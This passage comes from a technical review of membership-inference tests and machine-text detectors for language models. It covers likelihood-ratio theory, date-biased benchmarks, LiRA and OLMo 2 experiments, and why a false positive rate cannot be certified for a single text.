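Detection means deciding whether x came from Q or M. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test uses the ratio of x's probabilities under Q and M, which is Λ.

For membership, the hypotheses concern how the model came about. Either its developer drew all N training texts at random from Q, or the developer drew N − 1 texts and added x. The argument has five steps:

1. Assume a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly. The probability it gives to any text is then the text's share of the training set, so P_M(x) = k/N, where k is the number of copies of x.
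2. The rest of the training set follows the same distribution under both hypotheses once k is known, so k holds all the evidence.
3. Write q for P_Q(x). If nobody added x, the number of copies follows a binomial distribution with N draws, each with probability q. If somebody did, it is 1 plus a binomial with N − 1 draws.
4. Divide the probability of k copies under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first. Almost everything cancels, and k/(Nq) remains.
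5. Since k/N is P_M(x), the ratio is P_M(x)/q, which is Λ(x).

If a training set has a million texts and a short text has q equal to one in two million, chance alone would produce half a copy on average. A model gives a ratio of 2 if its training set holds one copy, and 6 if it holds three. For a paragraph of a novel, q is so small that a single copy would give an enormous ratio.

The membership half depends on its first step, which assumes that the model gives each text a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. No real language model does this. A paragraph that occurs once among trillions of tokens gets some other probability, and the model spreads most of its probability over texts that never occurred. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically train with a single pass over the data and that other scores may beat Λ in practice. In the idealized model, any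 probability above zero would prove that x was in the training set, so an auditor who only wanted to know that would not need Λ. The auditor would need the ratio only for the narrower question of whether somebody added x on top of the copies expected by chance.

The theorem also implies that a test's accuracy can exceed the 50% expected from guessing by at most √(KL(Q ‖ M)/8), where KL(Q ‖ M) is the divergence between human writing and the model's distribution. A divergence of 0.02 would cap accuracy at 55%. Because the limit depends on the distance between human text and model text, it applies most directly to detecting model-written text, which gets harder as models come to write more like people.

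### The comparison that the theorem leaves out

Both halves of the theorem use human text as the baseline. Membership inference compares members with human text that was not deliberately added to the training set, and detection compares generated text with human text. Neither compares members with generated text, so a score can be best at both tasks and still be useless for telling members from generated text.

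In the idealized limit, a model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training set, and generating a text amounts to picking a training text at random. Every generated text is then a copy, so training texts and generated texts have the same distribution and no score can separate them.

Real models generate mostly new text, so some difference exists. The average of log Λ for each class follows from the definitions:

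- newly generated text, under plain sampling: KL(M ‖ Q)
- human text the model has not seen: −KL(Q ‖ M)
- members: −KL(Q ‖ M) + g

Here g is the extra log-probability that members have, on average, over comparable non-members. Neither divergence can be negative, so generated text scores at least as high on average as unseen human text. Members score higher on average than generated text only if g is larger than the sum of the two divergences. Where memorization is weak, g is small, and even the theoretically best score then rates generated text as more member-like than the training data.

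### The same tests on both tasks

Koike and colleagues tested the theorem in practice by running 15 scores on both tasks. For membership, they used five sizes of Pythia and texts from five domains of the Pile, its training corpus, taking members from the training part and non-members from the held-out part. For detection, they used human texts and the output of three open models (GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat) in eight domains. They ranked the scores by average AUC on each task.

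The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.66, and 0.78 among the ten scores that did best on membership. Binoculars had the highest average on both lists. In the membership tests, its second model was a Pythia trained on a deduplicated version of the same corpus, so that model had probably seen most of the members too. It could not have served as a model that never saw them, as the reference models in LiRA do.

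The scores rank similarly on the two tasks, but they are much more accurate at detecting machine-written text than at identifying training members. On Wikipedia text with the largest Pythia model, the plain loss had a membership AUC of 0.565, Binoculars 0.606 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.629. In detection, Binoculars reached at least 0.995 on abstracts, books, news and poetry from all three generators. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two experiments used different texts and models. Still, a score that detects machine authorship almost perfectly and membership barely better than chance will mostly reflect authorship when a collection contains both members and machine-written text. Koike and colleagues also stress that the same score being best on both tasks does not imply similar accuracy on them.

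### Members against machine-written non-members

Researchers who test membership inference methods need texts that a model certainly did not train on, and some had begun to use synthetic text for this. To check this shortcut, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) directly compared training text with generated text in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*.

The target was GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model, and the members were Wikipedia and arXiv texts from its known training corpus. In the conventional test, human-written texts from outside the training data served as non-members. For the synthetic test, Naseh and Mireshghallah gave the first 30 tokens of each of those texts to a language model, which wrote a continuation of up to 200 tokens. The members stayed the same, and the continuations replaced the human non-members. On Wikipedia, the AUC of five membership scores changed as follows:

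| Author of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference ratio | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

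With continuations by Llama 3.1, the AUC of the plain loss fell from 0.66 to 0.20, so a randomly chosen member got a more member-like score than a randomly chosen continuation only 20% of the time. For Min-K%++ on text generated by the target model itself, this happened about 2% of the time.

An AUC far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the Min-K%++ score in that case gives an AUC of 0.976. Generated text and ordinary members were therefore easy to tell apart in this experiment, but the generated text looked more like training data than the members did, which is the opposite of what a membership test assumes. An auditor still can't reliably treat a very low loss as a sign of machine authorship and a moderately low loss as a sign of membership. The scores of members and unseen human texts overlap heavily, as the first row of the table shows, and memorized members also have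 very low losses, so this rule would group them with the generated text.

The reference ratio was also a partial exception to the pattern, although Naseh and Mireshghallah describe zlib as the only one. Its AUC was 0.061 on the target's own text but above 0.5 for three of the four other generators. On arXiv texts, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for all four. This is probably because any two language models predict a third model's fluent prose about equally well, so the ratio cancels most of the effect of fluency. Text by the target itself fits the target's probabilities better than the reference model's, so the ratio wrongly marks it as training text. The plain loss also had an AUC above 0.5 on arXiv for text by Llama 2 (0.69) and GPT-3.5 (0.61), so the reversal depends on the domain as well as on the score.

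### Why the compression score holds up

The zlib score is the model's loss divided by the text's compressed size. Koike and colleagues found that machine-written text compresses to a smaller size than human text, while members and human non-members compress about equally well. Generated text thus lowers both the loss and the compressed size.

Suppose the target model needs 600 bits to encode a human-written member and zlib needs 1,600. For a generated text of the same length, the model needs 450 bits and zlib needs 1,100. By loss alone, the generated text looks more like a member. Dividing the model's bits by zlib's gives 0.375 for the member and 0.41 for the generated text, so the zlib score correctly ranks the member first.

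This makes zlib a poor detector. In the experiment by Koike and colleagues, it ranked 10th of 15 scores on membership and 14th on detection, which they attribute to the cancellation. It did better in the synthetic test, where its AUC rose from 0.623 with human non-members to between 0.65 and 0.96 with machine-written ones. The members and the target model were the same throughout, so the score had not become better at finding traces of training. Its accuracy rose because the machine-written non-members were easier to compress. The zlib score is therefore sensitive to authorship too, which helps when the non-members are machine-written but would make members harder to identify if they were the machine-written texts.

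### Famous human texts that look machine-written

Detectors can also mistake memorized text for newly generated text. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it classified three as machine-generated. The United States Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76, close to the 0.73 of GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara. Language models have largely memorized the Constitution, so Falcon predicts each next word almost perfectly, and Binoculars flags text that a model could easily have produced.

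Hans and colleagues argue that this behaviour is consistent with what their method measures, since a memorized text is human writing that a language model is also likely to generate. Whether it is an error depends on the use. Flagging a copied passage may help someone checking for plagiarism, but someone removing machine-written pages from a training corpus would lose a human document. The other eight famous texts scored as human, so fame alone is not enough for a text to be flagged. A sample of 11 famous texts cannot show how common such flagging is among less famous memorized pages.

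### Members against generations in images

Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, defined the missing comparison as a task for image generators and called it member vs generated inference. A method has to distinguish every pair among three classes: natural images from the training set, natural images that the developers held out, and images that the model generated.

Likelihood-based scores often failed to separate training images (members) from the model's own output. At a false positive rate of 1%, one such score for a generator called RAR had a true positive rate of 99.5% on held-out images against generated images, 62.6% on members against held-out images, and zero on members against generated images. Another score, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, had rates of 88.2%, 36.2% and zero on the same three pairs. For a generator called VAR, however, the first score still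 reached 58.6% on members against generated images.

In the hardest case, Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish 169 training images that RAR had memorized from the near-exact copies it generated. Three existing scores had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.62, and true positive rates of at most 3% at a false positive rate of 5%. The researchers' own method had an AUC of 0.975 and a true positive rate of 93.5% at the same false positive rate.

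Their method gets its extra evidence from a component that likelihood scores ignore. Many image generators do not work on pixels. An encoder compresses an image into a smaller numerical form, the generator produces new examples of that form, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. Encoder and decoder together make up the autoencoder, written A below. Sending an image through it loses a little detail:

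- reconstruction ratio(x) = error between x and A(x) / error between A(x) and A(A(x))

A natural photograph loses much more detail on its first pass than on its second, so the ratio of first-pass loss to second-pass loss is high. A generated image has already come out of the decoder, so it loses only a little more detail on its first pass than on its second. For generators that build images from a fixed set of codes, Zhao and colleagues multiply this ratio by a quantization error, the loss from rounding the compressed image to the nearest codes. They remove the images they classify as generated using this score, then run an ordinary membership test on the rest.

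This filtering was still necessary with stronger membership tests. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues further trained a copy of each generator on 5,000 images that the original had made. When the original natural training images had to be distinguished from generated images that the copy had not been trained on, LiRA with five reference models found about 1% of the natural images, while the autoencoder method found over 99%. Five reference models are few for LiRA, but RMIA, which is designed to need fewer, found 65.7% for RAR and only 3.6% for VAR.

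### What might separate the two in text

Text carries no residue of having passed through a language model. A tokenizer converts characters to tokens and back without loss, so a sentence that a model reproduces exactly is the same string of characters as the original. A model may occasionally build a word from an unusual sequence of tokens, but the finished text does not show it. If a chatbot repeats a newspaper paragraph word for word, any score computed from only the text and the model must be the same for both copies. Telling which copy came from the chatbot requires outside evidence, such as a server log or the newspaper's date. A score could still separate memorized text from newly generated text.

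No three-way benchmark like the one for images appears to exist for language models. The closest equivalent is a test by Nassif and Cooper in *Telescope*, which describes a detector that measures the probability that the model would repeat the token it has just read.

- Telescope score(x) = average of −log p(token | all tokens up to and including that token)

A high score means that the model assigns repetition a low probability, which points to machine authorship. Nassif and Cooper suggest that models learn to assign these low probabilities early in training and continue to do so. They tested whether SmolLM-360M, a small open model, could separate human web pages from synthetic text when both had been in its training data. Telescope had an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.952 for ordinary perplexity and 0.769 for Binoculars. Membership cannot explain the separation because every text was in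 the training data, so this is good evidence that authorship leaves its own signal. But the human and synthetic collections also differ in subject and format, which may account for part of the separation. A different model wrote the synthetic text, so the test did not involve SmolLM's own generations.

Entropy can help tell memorized text from newly generated text. While a model recites a memorized passage, its predictions are nearly certain at most positions, so both the loss and the entropy stay close to zero for a long stretch. Newly generated text under plain sampling also has a loss close to its entropy, but the entropy is often well above zero because the model could have continued in many ways. Dividing the loss by the entropy, as Binoculars does, discards this difference in level. Entropy alone is not enough, however. Koike and colleagues found that it had an average membership AUC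 of 0.53 with the largest Pythia, and that its detection AUC on Wikipedia-style text ranged from 0.38 for GPT-2 XL to 0.99 for Llama 2. Predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, also has low entropy even when it has no memorized source.

An auditor can use the same difference without probabilities by asking the model to write the passage again. A 200-token passage with a loss of 0.03 per token, like the slogan's, has about a one in 400 chance of reappearing exactly under plain sampling. At a loss of 0.66, like the meeting sentence's, the chance is about one in 10⁵⁷. The n-gram coverage test of Hallinan and colleagues, which looks for the closest match among many continuations, should therefore give high scores to memorized text and low ones to most freshly sampled text. Greedy output would also score high, even if it isn't memorized, because it reappears every time the auditor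 supplies the same prompt. Ordinary members, which the model cannot recite, would score low, like most freshly sampled text.

The remaining possibility is to compare several models. A memorized text should be easy to predict only for models that trained on it, while fluent new prose should be easy for all of them. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested how much such a comparison can show. The OLMo 2 and Pythia model families both have public training corpora, and an index gives the exact number of copies of any sentence in each corpus. Nik Khah ran 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels through one model from each family. Because both models read the same sentence, its general difficulty should largely cancel, and the model whose corpus has more copies should have the lower loss.

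When Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same book, the difference in copies was weakly related to the difference in loss. The rank correlation was −0.084 for the pair of models with about 7 billion weights and −0.065 for the pair with about 13 billion. Only the smaller pair's result was statistically significant, and copy counts explained less than 1% of the variation. Comparing whole books gave a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it appears, because it rests on six points and the correlation fell to −0.49 for the larger pair, although memorization normally grows with model size. Nik Khah's preferred explanation is that the two model families differ in how easily they predict particular authors.

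The loss became clearly informative only for sentences with around a thousand copies or more, which were famous lines such as the openings of novels. All twelve famous lines in the study were common in both corpora, so both model families had many chances to memorize them. Comparing models is therefore least useful for the texts that a detector is most likely to mistake for machine writing, such as the Constitution.

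## How accurate are membership scores on fairly chosen test data?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for membership tests on large language models. But Koike and colleagues ran the plain loss test on Wikipedia text and got an AUC of 0.565, barely better than guessing. Much of the gap comes from how researchers chose the non-members.

### Old text against new text

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have used dates to separate members from non-members. WikiMIA, a benchmark released with the Min-K% score, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and those from 2023 or later as non-members. If a model was trained between those dates, its training data probably includes the old pages and cannot include the new ones.

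The labels are sound, but the old and new pages also differ in content. A page from 2023 names people, products and events that nobody had written about in 2021, and a model trained in 2021 will predict those names poorly. Its loss would probably be higher on the new page than on a page from 2016, even if it had trained on neither. A test can therefore do well on WikiMIA by telling new text from old.

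Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well this shortcut works using blind baselines, which are classifiers that sort members from non-members without querying the model. One baseline for WikiMIA extracts every date in a snippet and calls the snippet a member if the latest date falls before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best published membership test. A classifier that looked only at which words a snippet contains identified 94.7%, after training on 80% of the labelled snippets.

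Das and colleagues repeated the exercise on eight published benchmarks. Six of them split texts by date, and in the other two the members and non-members came from differently collected sources. The blind baseline beat the best published result on all eight, including these five:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published membership test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
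| BookMIA (older books against books from 2023 on) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all months against March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg books | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The bias in the arXiv rows is hard to remove. Meeus and colleagues first used all the arXiv papers in an open training corpus as members, and papers from March 2023, just after the corpus ended, as non-members. Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. In a 2024 review of the field, Meeus and colleagues acknowledged the problem with their earlier benchmark and narrowed the time gap by taking members only from February 2023.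 Their best test then found 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Some difference remained even across one month. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and papers from March were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either its name or a tag from the template of a conference with papers due that month.

The word-based classifiers learn from labelled members and non-members of the same benchmark, so an auditor could not use them. The membership scores they beat do not use such labels, so the baselines do not prove that Min-K%++ was responding to dates. Even so, a test can score highly on these benchmarks without any information about the model, as the baselines show, so a high score there is no evidence that the test detects membership.

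### Members and non-members from one collection

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of dates directly. Their benchmark, MIMIR, uses Pythia models and the Pile, with the same split between training and held-out texts that Koike and colleagues later used. Both parts come from the same sources over the same period. For comparison, Duan and colleagues then swapped the held-out Wikipedia texts for articles created from August 2023 onwards. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, gave these AUCs:

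| Non-members | Loss | Reference ratio | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbourhood comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Wikipedia texts from the Pile | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Wikipedia articles from August 2023 on | 0.680 | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.607 | 0.626 |

Both rows use the same model and draw members from the same Wikipedia data. Changing only the date of the non-members made a near-random test look useful. With properly held-out texts, no score on any Pythia model exceeded 0.6 except on GitHub code, where the best reached 0.717.

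Duan and colleagues trace the effect to shared phrases. They measured the share of seven-word sequences in each non-member that also occur in the training data. The share averaged above 30% for held-out Wikipedia texts and was 13.9% for the articles from 2023. Newer writing has less in common with the training corpus, so it is harder for the model to predict. To check this without using dates, they kept only held-out texts with an overlap of 20% or less. Because these texts were more unusual, the AUC of the plain loss on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and that of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792.

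The tests also miss slightly altered training texts. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member text with a random one, the loss test flagged none of the altered texts, even at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. Someone checking whether a model absorbed a confidential memo would probably still count the altered copy as a leak.

All five scores in MIMIR take little compute and don't require the auditor to train a model. They may fail because training leaves little trace of a single document, or only because they are poor at detecting that trace.

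### LiRA at scale

Hayes and colleagues tried to separate those two explanations with a much stronger test, LiRA with 128 reference models per target. They trained more than 4,000 models on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Each model was trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs, and the amount of data grew in proportion to the model's size.

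| Weights (millions) | Training texts (millions) | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 7 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 15.1 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 24.4 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 30.2 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 50.9 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing for every model, so training on a text once leaves a trace. But the best AUC was just below 0.7, even with a test that no outsider could afford. Hayes and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve on such models.

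The researchers expected about the same accuracy at every size, and they have no firm explanation for the dip at 489 million weights. When they instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the true positive rate rose steadily with size, which suggests that accuracy depends on how large a model is relative to its data. The largest model they tested is small by current standards, so the figures may not apply exactly to commercial systems.

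The verdicts on individual texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million texts and used each model in turn as the target, so about 64 targets had trained on each text. The probability that LiRA correctly called such a text a member averaged 0.543, and for a typical text it varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.143. For many texts, the probability was therefore above 0.5 with some targets and below it with others, although all of these targets had trained on them. The targets differed in the random seed, which sets the order of the training data, and in the rest of the training set. If a developer retrained the same model on the same novel with a new seed, the verdict on the novel might well change.

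### Re-running part of an open model's training

Two studies from October 2026 use OLMo 2, the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to observing the effect of one document on a real model. OLMo 2 1B is trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. AI2 released the model from before mid-training and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues repeated mid-training with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents of their own. AI2's original run then served as a nearly identical model that had not been trained on those documents.

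They first arranged the documents in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. With "score" standing for a document's log-likelihood per token, they calculated:

- gain(d) = score of d under the re-run model − score of d under AI2's model
- effect of training = average over pairs of gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out document)

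The effect was 0.0221 for 4,832 pairs of previously unseen arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, each inserted once. That would lower a perplexity of 6.0 to about 5.9. In the invented example, training on the ferry sentence lowered its loss by 0.15.

An effect that small can be measured across thousands of documents, but it rarely shows whether a single document was in the training data. With AI2's twin model as the reference, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and found 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing by the expected variation of each token's score raised the share found to 8.8%, and setting a separate cut-off for each kind of source raised it to 31.4%. Outsiders don't have such a twin. A reference that AI2 had trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the twin's advantage over chance. Scores that used no reference model had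 AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, which is chance level.

Banaei and colleagues also put both models through AI2's full process for turning a base model into an assistant. About 89% of the average effect and 74% of the AUC's advantage over chance remained, leaving an AUC of about 0.70. The experiment covers one small model, and the inserted documents were added in the last part of its main training, aligned with the start of the model's context window. The late insertion and the alignment both make detection easier than it would be for most documents in a pretraining corpus.

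*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, using nine kinds of text from all stages of training. Members and non-members were matched by word frequencies, and where possible by quality and date. A blind word-based classifier scored an AUC of 0.50 on the matched data, so vocabulary did not reveal the labels. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both the simple zlib score and one method trained on labelled examples. Min-K%++, which had led on WikiMIA, averaged 0.56. Deliberately mismatching the members and non-members moved AUCs by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 gap between the best average and chance.

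These averages combine kinds of data with very different results. On texts from the pretraining stage, the plain loss averaged 0.56, in line with MIMIR. The higher figures came mostly from curated mathematics problems in the mid-training data.

Shi and colleagues may have inflated the tests' scores by discarding every candidate non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that a similar filter raises scores by leaving only unusual texts. A word-based classifier would not detect this effect because it does not check texts against the training data. However, a text that shares long passages with the training data is hardly a clean non-member, and without a filter a test would score lower for recognising those passages.

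### What makes a text easier to detect

Repetition has the clearest effect on accuracy. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights in two ways, with the same total amount of training. One pass over the full data gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half the data gave 0.744. When they trained a model with 140 million weights on the same 7 million texts for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. (The 0.573 is below the 0.683 in the table because the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, was different.) At very low false positive rates, however, LiRA sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

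Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. Between four and eight copies, their test began to identify most members at a false positive rate of 1%. Removing near-duplicates from the corpus should therefore make detection harder, and Duan and colleagues found lower scores on models trained on deduplicated data. Hayes and colleagues found almost no change (0.683 against 0.680), but their procedure removed only about 4% of C4.

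Long texts and texts with uncommon words are easier to detect. In a long text, a small advantage can add up over more tokens while chance variation averages out. Long texts are also easier to extract, although Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the texts that LiRA had correctly flagged.

Texts that the model saw late in training are also easier to detect, because later updates partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates retained at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage. Even so, a document's position made little difference to the final model. The learning rate falls steadily during this stage, so early documents initially changed the weights more, which probably offset much of the forgetting.

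Membership scores are usually more accurate when the training set is smaller, since each text then has more influence on the model. With about 524,000 training texts instead of 7 million, the model with 140 million weights reached an AUC of 0.864 after two passes over the data and close to 1 after thirteen. After a single pass, however, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with around a million texts and was below 0.7 with much smaller and much larger sets.

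Pooling many texts from one source improves accuracy more than any improvement to the scores. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 20 documents by their average score, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a significance level of 5%. It took 14 pairs when the reference model was trained in a different data order, and 87 when the only reference was the published model from before mid-training.

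The matched partners are essential here because even arXiv documents that nobody had inserted became more probable under the re-run model, by 0.0421 per token. The model had trained on other arXiv papers. An inserted arXiv paper gained 0.0232 over its held-out partner, which is a smaller increase. A publisher who pooled its articles without comparable articles known to be absent from the training data could mistake training on a competitor's journalism for training on its own.

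### The strong claims of 2026

Fine-tuning combines several of these advantages. It usually makes several passes over a small collection, and no later training overwrites the traces. Most of the highest scores published in 2026 come from fine-tuned models.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) scores only the positions where the model guesses wrong. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) pushes the model slightly away from a text and measures how the model's internal values change. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about the text.

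| Method | Target models | Non-members | AUC | Date difference excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error positions (Ilić and colleagues) | GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 texts | 10,000 other texts from the same dataset | 0.77 to 0.99 | Yes |
| Attention (Zaree and colleagues) | Pretrained LLaMA, OPT, GPT-NeoX and Pythia models | WikiMIA pages from 2023 on; Pile texts for Pythia | 0.93 to 0.997 on WikiMIA; 0.66 to 1.0 on the Pile | No on WikiMIA; unclear on the Pile |
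| Gradient drift (Ranjan and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the members | Questions about later events, or with wrong answers | 0.90 to 0.9998 | No |
| Quiz questions (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open models, fine-tuned on half of each dataset | The other half of each dataset | 0.87 on average | Yes |

The result for error positions is the most solid of the four. Ilić and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. At each position where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, they record whether the log-probability of the correct token rose or fell:

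- EZ(x) = total of the rises / total of the falls

If the rises add up to 1.2 and the falls to 0.4, the score is 3. The score is designed this way because a training step pushes the correct token in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. A token at 0.95 gets almost no push, while one at 0.03 gets nearly the maximum, so most of the evidence is at tokens the model got wrong.

On news articles, the method found 82.6% of members of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at a false positive rate of 1%. The share fell to 1.5% when Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same articles with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer fine-tuned a model therefore can't interpret a negative result. The auditor also needs the original model for comparison,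 and can get it only if the developer started from an open model. Ilić and colleagues describe pretrained models as an open challenge for their method.

Of the four groups, only Zaree and colleagues tested models as their developers released them. Their near-perfect figures come from WikiMIA, which uses old pages as members and new pages as non-members. Their method trains a classifier on labelled examples of both, so it can learn any difference between them, including age.

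Their results on the Pile should be more reliable, but the simple scores they ran for comparison are suspiciously high. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.70 on medical papers and 0.86 on mathematics exercises. Duan and colleagues got 0.504 and 0.485 from the equivalent loss test on a model of the same size trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication accounts for some of the gap, but the higher figures look more like those Duan and colleagues got after removing non-members that overlapped with the training data. On general web pages, where the two studies' simple scores nearly agree, attention signals reached 0.66 to 0.71, against at most 0.55 for the alternatives. That may be a real improvement, though the method requires the model's weights and a supply of known members.

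The figures for gradient drift are weak evidence that it detects membership. Ranjan and colleagues turned facts into questions and answers, and fine-tuned the models on the members. Some of the non-members ask about events after the model's original training, so members and non-members again differ by date. Others pair a question with a wrong answer. A model can reject Lyon as the capital of France without having trained on that question, so the classifier may have learned to tell true answers from false ones.

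Chen and colleagues avoided the date problem by collecting four datasets from after the models' training cut-offs and fine-tuning the models on half of each. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions for every text, and a text counted as a member if the target model answered at least two correctly. The method needs no probabilities, so it works on closed models. Its average AUC was 0.87, but the rule is loose. If each question has four options, the rule would flag about 26% of non-members even if the model knew nothing about them and guessed at random. General knowledge would raise that share. Accuracy was also lower on the larger datasets, which suggests the method would do poorly on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

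## Can a membership finding be given a reliable false positive rate?

Banaei and colleagues could attach an error rate to their test because they had decided by coin flip which documents OLMo 2 would be trained on. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book has only the book and the finished model, and she must convince a sceptical third party, perhaps a judge. She has to show how likely her test would be to flag the book if the model had never been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can supply that number for a large commercial model.

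### The model that nobody can train

Zhang, Das and colleagues treat the accusation as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text x. To make this precise, they imagine a developer who has collected a training set that includes x and then flips a coin. On heads the developer deletes x before training, and on tails x stays in. The author needs this quantity:

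- false positive rate for x = probability that the test flags x, over repeated training runs without x

The false positive rate for a text x is how often the test would flag x across models trained without it. To estimate the rate directly, someone would have to train many models on the same data minus x and run the test on each. LiRA does roughly this with small reference models, but no outsider can do it for a large commercial model.

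Auditors usually take the one model they have, run the test on many texts that it certainly did not train on, and count how many the test flags. This rate can be very different from the false positive rate for a particular text x, which is the share of models not trained on x that the test would flag. Zhang, Das and colleagues show this with a hypothetical example. Suppose that, by chance, half of the models not trained on x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1. On every other non-member, the loss is always 1. If the test flags any loss below 0.5, an auditor who checks the other non-members will find no false positives, even though the true rate for x is 50%.

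Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's verdict on the same text could change by chance from one training run to the next. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, also note that a low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for one kind of text. If legal boilerplate makes up 5% of the non-members, a test that flags a fifth of it and no other non-members has an average false positive rate of 1%, but a law publisher testing its boilerplate would face a rate of 20%.

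The argument does not rule out every use of membership inference. Researchers who train their own models can sample from the null hypothesis by training models without the text in question. Someone who uses a membership score only to decide which outputs to check by hand does not need an exact error rate.

An owner can also calculate the false positive rate without retraining if she draws x at random from a known set of alternatives before publishing it. A random string hidden in a text can meet this condition, but an ordinary article usually can't, because nobody chose it at random from a known set.

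### Stand-ins for the missing model

Auditors most often estimate the false positive rate on text published after the model's cutoff date, when its developer stopped collecting data. Such texts are non-members, but Das and colleagues used blind baselines to show that they differ from older texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a better test would not help, because its error rate would still be measured on the wrong kind of text.

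Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike. It also restricts the claim to what the owner published in those last weeks, so a newspaper could not test the rest of its archive. The cutoff itself may be inexact, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be later than the official date. The test may also miss training that did happen. If a developer with a February 2023 cutoff had copied arXiv a year earlier, every paper from February 2023 would be a non-member, even though the model had trained on many older ones. Texts that have been online for years are also more likely to have copies elsewhere in the training data, so the newest texts are among the least likely to leave a detectable trace.

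Another proposal is to compare the published text with drafts that the author never released. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason alone. More seriously, publishing a text changes what other people write.

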